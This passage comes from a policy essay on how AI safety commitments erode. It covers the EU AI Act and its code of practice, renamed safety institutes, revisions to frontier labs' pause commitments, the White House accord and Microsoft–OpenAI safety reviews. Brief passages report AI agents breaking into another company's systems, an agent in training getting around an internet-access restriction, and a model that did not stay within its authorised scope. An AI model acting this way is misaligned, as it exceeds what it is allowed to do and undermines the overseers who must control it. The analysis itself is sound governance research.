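| Assessment by outsiders | Generally required, with deep access to the model | Make it optional, and let outsiders only send queries to the model | Required, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators |
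| Protection of model weights | Detailed controls, such as storage on dedicated devices | Remove the specific measures and concentrate on security goals | A security goal, with listed controls that providers may replace with equally effective ones |

The first measure became weaker. The second was kept, with exceptions. A company could abuse one of these exceptions by searching half-heartedly for evaluators, but the final code is still much closer to the second draft than to what the companies had requested. The third measure became more flexible, and whether it also became weaker depends on how strictly the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, judges the alternatives.

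Other parts became clearer or stricter. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes more specific transparency duties and an explicit duty to update outdated documentation. In the copyright chapter, the drafters narrowed the definition of the piracy websites that companies should avoid when collecting training data. They also added a requirement that the documentation for open-source models warn users against infringing copyright, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

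The number of commitments fell from at least 21 in the second draft to 18 in the third and 12 in the final code. Because the drafters merged and reorganised commitments along the way, this drop does not by itself show that the final code requires less of companies.

### Did the companies cause these changes?

The companies asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the main list, and the third draft moved it to a list of optional risks. This order of events doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because the companies' own paper shows that the drafters had already raised the possibility in the feedback form for the second draft.

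The drafters also had a technical reason. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, they argued that model developers cannot know every product in which others will use their models, so the makers of those products should answer for human rights violations. For example, a company that uses a language model to sort job applications knows which applicants it rejects, but the model's developer usually doesn't.

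This argument has some merit, but if the model itself consistently gives women lower scores, hundreds of employers might each have to discover and correct the same fault. Civil society groups strongly criticised the change. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blames the change on a narrow reading of the law, under which a risk counts as systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. CDT points out that the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of risk.

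Lobbying, law and technical difficulty all favoured the same outcome on discrimination but not on outside assessment, which makes the outside assessment measure more informative. The companies objected to it at least as strongly, and called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line". There is also a technical case against such access, since it could create new ways to steal a model. Yet the instruction to use independent outside experts remained in the third draft, as techUK (2025) noted, and in the final code. The companies evidently could not get whatever they wanted by hinting that they might refuse to sign.

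### What a company gains by refusing to sign

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it meets its duties. From August 2026, the Commission can fine companies that do not. The law also allowed the Commission to issue its own binding rules if the code wasn't ready in time or was inadequate.

Suppose the duties in the Act cost a company 7 to fulfil whether or not it signs the code, and the code's extra measures cost another 3, so signing costs 10. If the company can prove its compliance without the code for 2, refusing costs 9, and it will refuse. The drafters could persuade it to sign by cutting the cost of the extra measures from 3 to 2, but they would have no reason to cut it to zero. If proving compliance without the code costs 4, refusing costs 11, and the company will sign the code as it stands.

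A threat to refuse can therefore weaken only the part of the code that goes beyond the law. This may be why the companies repeatedly argued that particular measures exceeded the Act. If they could persuade the drafters that the law didn't require a measure, they could avoid it by refusing the code. The United States had a much stronger position in the treaty talks, because staying out would have left it with no duties at all.

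In the summer of 2025, most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected mainly to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it and complained that the code went far beyond the AI Act.

These decisions don't suggest that the safety measures were the main obstacle. xAI accepted them and rejected the rest of the code, and Meta stayed out even after the drafters moved discrimination off the main list. Several companies that signed might have accepted a stricter code. The EU could have found out only by publishing one, and a few more refusals would have left the AI Office to check each company's separate method of compliance.

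### Late technical standards

For high-risk uses of AI, such as software used to rank job applicants or decide who gets credit, the AI Act relies on technical standards instead of a code. The Act requires providers to manage risks and keep their systems accurate and secure, and the standards should explain how. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but one that follows a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty.

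The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies hold the votes and send the experts, many of whom work for technology companies or consultancies. A large American company can take part through its European offices. No company can veto a standard alone, but the committee looks for consensus, so a determined group of experts can slow the work down.

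The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. The first one to gain legal effect, on quality management, did so on 14 October 2026, when the EU cited it in its Official Journal, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That was more than two months after providers of most high-risk systems were originally due to comply, on 2 August 2026.

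Technical difficulty could explain much of this delay. The Commission made its request in 2023, when the law was still under negotiation, so the committee began work without a final text. It also had to turn fundamental rights into engineering requirements, and it is much harder to specify how a hiring system should treat two groups of applicants fairly than to test whether a cable overheats.

Companies may also be delaying the standards deliberately, though delay alone is not evidence that anyone obstructed the work. In Simcoe's study of internet standards, conflict over who would benefit slowed committees down. A company that prefers no duty has an even stronger reason to prolong the talks, because the duty is hard to apply without a standard. A comparison like Simcoe's within JTC 21 could show whether the standards that would cost companies most were also the slowest.

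### Postponing the high-risk duties

In July 2026, an EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

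Of the changes in this section, this one comes closest to erosion. The member states and the European Parliament had adopted a binding text with dates, and they later made it less demanding. The missing standards were a reason to expect companies to struggle to comply, but they were not evidence that people would be safe without the duties for another 16 months. But the content of the duties survived, and the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so a general loss of interest in regulation does not explain the change.

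Unequal exit options do not explain this delay well. A member state cannot leave the AI Act without leaving the EU, and few large companies would give up the European market to avoid the Act. The requirement loosened anyway, so a shared rule can weaken even when nobody has a good exit option.

Some of the pressure on the AI Act came from inside the EU. Sweden's prime minister called in 2025 for a pause in the rollout, as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). France had proposed adding general-purpose models to the Act, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and a Mistral co-founder who had been a French minister was warning that the Act could kill the company. France now stood to lose more from a strict rule, though it had gained no new way to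 leave the EU.

The United States also lobbied against the AI Act's implementation and threatened tariffs over foreign rules it considered unfair to American technology companies. The EU depends on American trade and military support, and that dependence may have given the pressure some influence. However, the late standards gave European governments a reason to postpone the duties even without American pressure. Because the two coincided, the new dates alone do not show which mattered more.

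The postponement also matters for the treaty, because in May 2026 the EU had promised to carry out the treaty's duties on companies through the AI Act. About ten weeks later, it delayed part of that Act. The EU broke no promise, since the treaty was not in force. But a strict partner that meets a shared requirement through its own law can loosen the requirement in practice by changing that law, without renegotiating the shared text.

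The new dates are fixed, so another late standard would not automatically delay the duties again. But committee members have seen that duties can be postponed when standards are late. If that happens again, it will be harder to attribute the delay to an unfinished law.

### A network of safety institutes changes its name

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI. Other countries followed, and a year later the institutes formed an international network. The network set no common safety limit for models. Its members compared testing methods and ran some tests together, so weakening this arrangement would mean studying fewer risks or testing less thoroughly.

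In February 2025, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. A few months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Some of the members' work changed too. The British government had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but the renamed institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The American institute gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task fits poorly with membership in a network that is supposed to develop common methods, since foreign regulators might want to use them.

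Testing for other dangers continued. After both institutes had changed their names, Kraus noted that several institutes were still working together on tests for AI threats. In October 2026, the American standards agency that houses the renamed institute joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that the practices cover incidents during training and evaluation. This is safety work by any ordinary definition, although the institute's name no longer includes the word "safety".

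The pattern is consistent with other members adjusting to keep the United States in the network. The Trump administration associated "AI safety" with left-wing social policy, and among the subjects it disliked most were bias and misinformation, which the British institute dropped while keeping its work on security. The American institute could also have left the network without losing much, whereas the others would have lost a partner close to most of the leading AI companies.

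But Britain changed its institute's name before the United States did, and its government had its own reasons to present AI as an opportunity for growth. Kraus also notes that France had begun planning a more optimistic AI summit before Trump's election. Attributing the change to an American exit option would require minutes or letters in which members discussed the risk of the United States leaving. It would also require the network's test plans from before and after December 2025, to show whether members dropped any joint test along with the old name.

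## Later versions of AI companies' joint safety pledges

The government institutes never agreed on a safety limit for AI models. AI companies came closer in May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models and to define thresholds above which a risk was "intolerable", as Longterm Wiki summarises the text. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, along with companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

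The signatories all promise to stop at certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds in a framework that it writes and can change without asking the others. In the medical AI project, the equivalent would be the three partners promising never to exceed "the limit" and each then choosing its own number.

A company loses little by leaving such an arrangement, because it doesn't have to announce that it is leaving. It can raise its threshold or add an exception and remain on the list of signatories. It mainly risks its reputation with customers, employees and legislators. Companies can also fail to keep a voluntary pledge without amending it. At the previous summit, in 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in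 Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The duty to pause in four frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In July 2026, its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The table compares the companies' frameworks on this point.

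| Company | Earlier commitment | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before a model reaches the next capability level | February 2026: a firm duty to delay only in two situations, both defined by what rivals are doing |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
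| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put work on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: may make its own measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" threshold if it cannot reduce the risk | By July 2026: weakened or removed, in the reviewers' judgement |

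OpenAI made a smaller change than Anthropic, which replaced its general duty altogether. OpenAI's clause lets it relax a requirement only after publicly acknowledging the change and judging that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents. Five of the companies also completed a survey. This method can show that a published promise has changed, but not why a company changed it or whether it would have kept the old one. The panel accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", which is a judgement about motive, and several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, so a company can drop a pause commitment and still do more for safety than its competitors.

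### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The promise applied whatever other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company kept its firm commitment to delay development and deployment in two situations.

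| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' efforts to reduce risk |

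Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to finish such a model, but only two of the rivals have strong safeguards. Neither clause applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and the third rival is careless. If that rival falls far behind, the second clause applies. The least careful company near the front therefore determines whether Anthropic has to wait, much as the lowest dike determines how safe everyone is on Hirshleifer's island.

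Both clauses also depend on evidence about competitors, who have reasons to keep their capabilities and safeguards secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement.

The new version added requirements that Anthropic publish a list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic has carried out at least some of this. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes a section on changes to the policy. In October it completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

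These additions make a loosening easier to see, but they don't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic could go ahead with a model it considered dangerous in absolute terms by arguing that the model added little to the risk from other companies' systems. If that argument played a major role in the decision, the Risk Report would need approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Allowing this argument is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul, unless a company defines intolerable risk relative to what its rivals are doing. Of the changes to the companies' frameworks, this one comes closest to eroding a shared requirement.

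### The company's reasons and its critics

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

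Anthropic also thought that governments had moved slowly and that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that it was "currently not possible" to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the required safeguards loosely enough to meet them. Outsiders would have found that harder to notice than the change it made, but Anthropic decided that it would undermine the policy's purpose.

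In the policy, Anthropic gives rivalry as the main reason for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting in anticipation. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

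Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, rejects this defence. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that the companies caused the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting a Californian safety law. Such choices are evidence of the company's intentions, but they don't oblige it to choose the same way again.

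### Smaller edits to the same policy

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some edits made it stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the two clauses on delay don't cover. This is weaker than a duty to pause, but it addresses the most obvious gap.

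Other edits changed the thresholds. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" dangerous groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May, it has covered only a model that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that greatly helped such a team but couldn't replace a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about.

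The threshold for AI that automates AI research changed too. It now requires either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI plausibly helps to double the overall pace of progress. Suppose the field used to advance by 10 units a year and would now advance by only 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. The second test is not met, because the overall pace has not risen, even though AI has doubled what the pace would have been. In the two clauses on the duty to delay, "highly capable" now means a model that crosses this threshold, so Anthropic can change when it must delay by redefining the threshold, without editing those clauses.

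The earlier versions had similar revisions. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It wrote in its published list of changes that the short interval led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the same month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Anthropic did not mention competitors in either explanation. Both explanations may be sensible, but when a company relaxes a rule just after missing it, or just as it begins to apply, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason is good or bad.

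### Pauses, outside evaluators and new laws

Some companies paused some work in 2026 anyway. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it announced a broader pause after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

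OpenAI accepted these delays without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But it stopped because something had gone wrong, and the earlier commitments were meant to make companies stop before that happened. A company that reacts responsibly to an accident might still cross a danger threshold if no accident has happened yet.

The companies also made a new promise, stricter than their earlier ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would be able to enter Anthropic's offices, use its systems, see internal risk assessments, and publish their findings subject to limited confidentiality rules. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

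Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how recruitment can spread one company's good practice to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in it. The recruits have good alternatives and prefer the stricter employer, so they resemble the strict partner who can leave in the bargaining models. Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, though, and nobody has measured how much recruitment contributed to OpenAI's decision.

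The two companies may have fallen short of the original promise within about three months. In early December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both had let evaluators in but were not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still thinks the arrangement does some good.

Legal duties are harder to abandon. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call on developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for this regulation. The Californian law also requires large developers to follow what they publish and to justify any material change. It therefore deters companies from breaking a framework more than from amending it, and a company can still weaken its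 next one.

A company can also limit its legal obligations by writing two documents. Anthropic meets these transparency requirements through documents such as its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls that framework weaker and objects that it contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. The law could then hold the company to the less demanding document and leave the more ambitious one voluntary.

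### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but would face no penalty under the accord.

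The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit while meeting very different standards. But the signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards.

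Five of the six companies had been among the original signatories in Seoul. The accord gives the companies more specific duties on auditing and oversight, but none of its four layers of control includes a threshold at which a company must stop. This omission suggests that the companies and the White House were no longer keen to repeat the Seoul promise to stop, but it doesn't by itself weaken the Seoul commitments, which the accord doesn't replace.

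The White House AI accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This clearly assigns responsibility for each model, but it leaves no company responsible for the risk that all the models create together. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had cited that combined risk to justify changing its pause commitment.

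### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

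Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. The decision is therefore good evidence that competition doesn't rule out a precautionary pause, even for a company that has just made its duty to pause conditional on competitors.

It is less clear whether the company's policy required the delay. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary, the *Financial Times* reported earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Amodei presented the November measures as voluntary and still considered stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He also argued that voluntary commitments are not enough,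 because a single company that ignores safety standards could put the public at risk.

### Rivalry or better knowledge

Better knowledge explains many of the smaller edits to Anthropic's policy. The company learned that frequent tests were rushed and that some definitions were ambiguous, and it tightened some rules and loosened others. Better knowledge is a weaker explanation for why the company relaxed its duty to pause. Anthropic had learned that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure and that some safeguards are hard for one company to build alone, but neither finding is evidence that a model without those safeguards is safe enough. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, as Anthropic did under the old policy.

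Rivalry explains the weaker duty to pause much better than advances in measurement do. A company that had only learned more about measurement would have had reason to rewrite its thresholds, but not to add provisions about its competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added such provisions. Their published reasons are not conclusive, because a company looks better citing pressure from competitors than admitting it wants more revenue. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, since a pause costs a company more revenue when its customers can go elsewhere.

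The case provides little evidence about *unequal* exit, because every signatory can easily rewrite its own framework. Anthropic changed its policy because it expected others to go ahead without it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing.

Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much rivalry matters. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. For Anthropic alone, he announced an experimental wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The company may extend it over time, and a first trial would probably be short in any case. Still, Anthropic seems to be making a large allowance for its competitors by starting with 14 days when it waits alone, given that it considers 60 reasonable when everyone must wait.

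## Contracts, incidents and interviews from joint AI work

Each company that signed the Seoul pledge chose its own thresholds. Three years earlier, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new AI models before release, which was closer to a shared requirement. Their partnership resembles the medical AI project, since OpenAI trained the models while Microsoft supplied the computers and much of the money.

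### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government before the first AI safety summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their employees recorded in detail the risks they found and what they did about them, drawing on adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. By October 2023, several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. Microsoft then reviewed each finished product separately, because it could add safeguards to the product, such as content filters.

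Microsoft didn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't compare earlier and later versions as they can with Anthropic's policy. It also advised readers to consult both its paper and a separate one from OpenAI for a full account of the safety work on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. Each company could describe its own part of the work, and the board was supposed to bring the two parts together.

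Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and quit in April 2024, thought that the company's safety procedures, including this board, rarely slowed anything down. He said so in a *New York Times* report that the NZ Herald republished. As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues discuss, a record of few delays doesn't show whether the review was demanding.

### The test in India

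Kokotajlo's main example was a new version of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which Microsoft quietly began testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft never got the board's approval. The board reportedly found out when users complained that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

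Microsoft has given different accounts of its tests in India. It gave its earliest statement to Semafor for *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed Kokotajlo's claims in 2024. The company then reversed its position in 2026, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

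| Date | Microsoft's account of the model it tested in India |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tests of a chat feature began in late 2020 with "earlier models" |
| June 2024 | The tests didn't use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model |
| April 2026 | Bing had tested GPT-4 in India |

Microsoft could have started with older models in 2020 and switched to GPT-4 in 2022, so its 2023 statement may have been accurate. The 2024 denial is harder to defend if the later confirmation is genuine. Madhyamam doesn't quote Microsoft, though, and an admission this important needs a better source.

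The admission reportedly followed Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in *The New Yorker*. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes their account of how Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test. An employee asked McCauley as she left a meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach was "just kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test.

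The accounts are not fully independent of one another. Kokotajlo and McCauley both learned of the test second-hand. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that Altman failed to tell the directors. All of this comes from OpenAI's side, much of it from people who had fallen out with Altman, so a clear confirmation from Microsoft would be stronger evidence than another former employee's recollection.

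Shaw also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. This is puzzling because Microsoft had said that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. The companies may have had a review procedure before they had a board of that name. If so, it is unclear whose approval the 2022 test needed.

An unapproved test would count as a breach of the review requirement rather than erosion of it. Ignoring the breach is closer to eroding enforcement, since Microsoft would have learned that it could skip the review without consequences. But if Shaw is right about the 2023 release, the next and much larger launch did go through a review, so the requirement had not simply lapsed.

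### Was OpenAI too dependent to object?

OpenAI seems to have been the stricter partner on Bing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway (relayed in Lokmat Times, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, 2023). OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in it in 2023, so OpenAI had good reason not to object loudly to a test in India.

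That is only an inference from the companies' positions. None of these accounts mentions a threat by Microsoft to withhold money or chips. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a successful Bing, and it had itself released ChatGPT in November 2022.

A later episode suggests that commercial pressure could weaken the review without Microsoft's involvement. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. The Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer argued Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, without a safety review. The two claims probably concern the same model.

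If these accounts are accurate, each partner avoided a review at least once. Microsoft did so while it supplied the money and computers, and OpenAI's chief executive did so while his company depended on Microsoft for both. Microsoft's better exit option alone would not predict the second episode. A wish to release products quickly explains both episodes, although OpenAI's dependence could still explain why nobody there stopped the test in India.

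OpenAI also fell short of other promises without a partner threatening to leave. In 2023, the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. According to thezvi's excerpts from *The New Yorker*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put the actual share at 1–2%. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

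The trial was a poor place to find out how well the joint review worked. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that the judge told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assessing events that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume, so his testimony doesn't establish that they happened.

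### What Microsoft's money bought in 2019

The contract between the companies had affected a safety commitment before the joint board existed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project, and to help it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. According to Tech Brew, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made keeping this "merge and assist" clause his top safety demand in negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment.

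As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. In the account thezvi quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

The charter was OpenAI's own promise, not a shared requirement, so this isn't strictly erosion. A veto over mergers would also have left OpenAI free to stop racing or offer a rival some help. But the episode shows how a partner with money can weaken a safety commitment through a different document, a change that comparing versions of the charter would not reveal.

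In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned to OpenAI within days. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

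The dispute was about Altman's conduct, and no particular limit was under negotiation. Still, OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss him, but its partner Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. In the bargaining models, an outside option like this works by making someone's departure believable.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft also excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to prevent such an important technology from coming under purely commercial control. It also gave OpenAI some leverage, because declaring AGI would have denied Microsoft access to the new technology.

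The companies renegotiated in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. It needed Microsoft's consent, and its investor SoftBank could cut billions of dollars from a planned investment if the change didn't happen by the end of the year. The *Financial Times* reported in June that Microsoft was ready to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. A delay would therefore have hurt OpenAI much more than Microsoft. Under Nash's formula, that difference in disagreement payoffs should shift the terms in Microsoft's favour.

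They announced the new terms in October 2025.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that AGI exists | OpenAI's board decides | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
| Microsoft's access to models after AGI | None | Continues until 2032, with safety guardrails |
| OpenAI's supply of computing power | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | Microsoft gives up that right, and OpenAI commits to buying $250 billion of its cloud services |
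| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, alone or with other partners |

The change to Microsoft's access comes close to being a documented case of erosion. The partners replaced an agreed limit with a weaker one, and the side that benefited was under less pressure to reach a deal. The new guardrails could provide some protection, but the announcement didn't specify them. It is debatable whether the original clause was a safety requirement, though, since it settled who would control an advanced system and didn't address whether that system was safe. The independent panel could also be an improvement, because OpenAI had a financial motive to declare AGI early.

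OpenAI also gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere, which reduced its dependence on Microsoft. Schizer testified that the nonprofit behind OpenAI had given up significant value in both the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly assessing what it received. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion.

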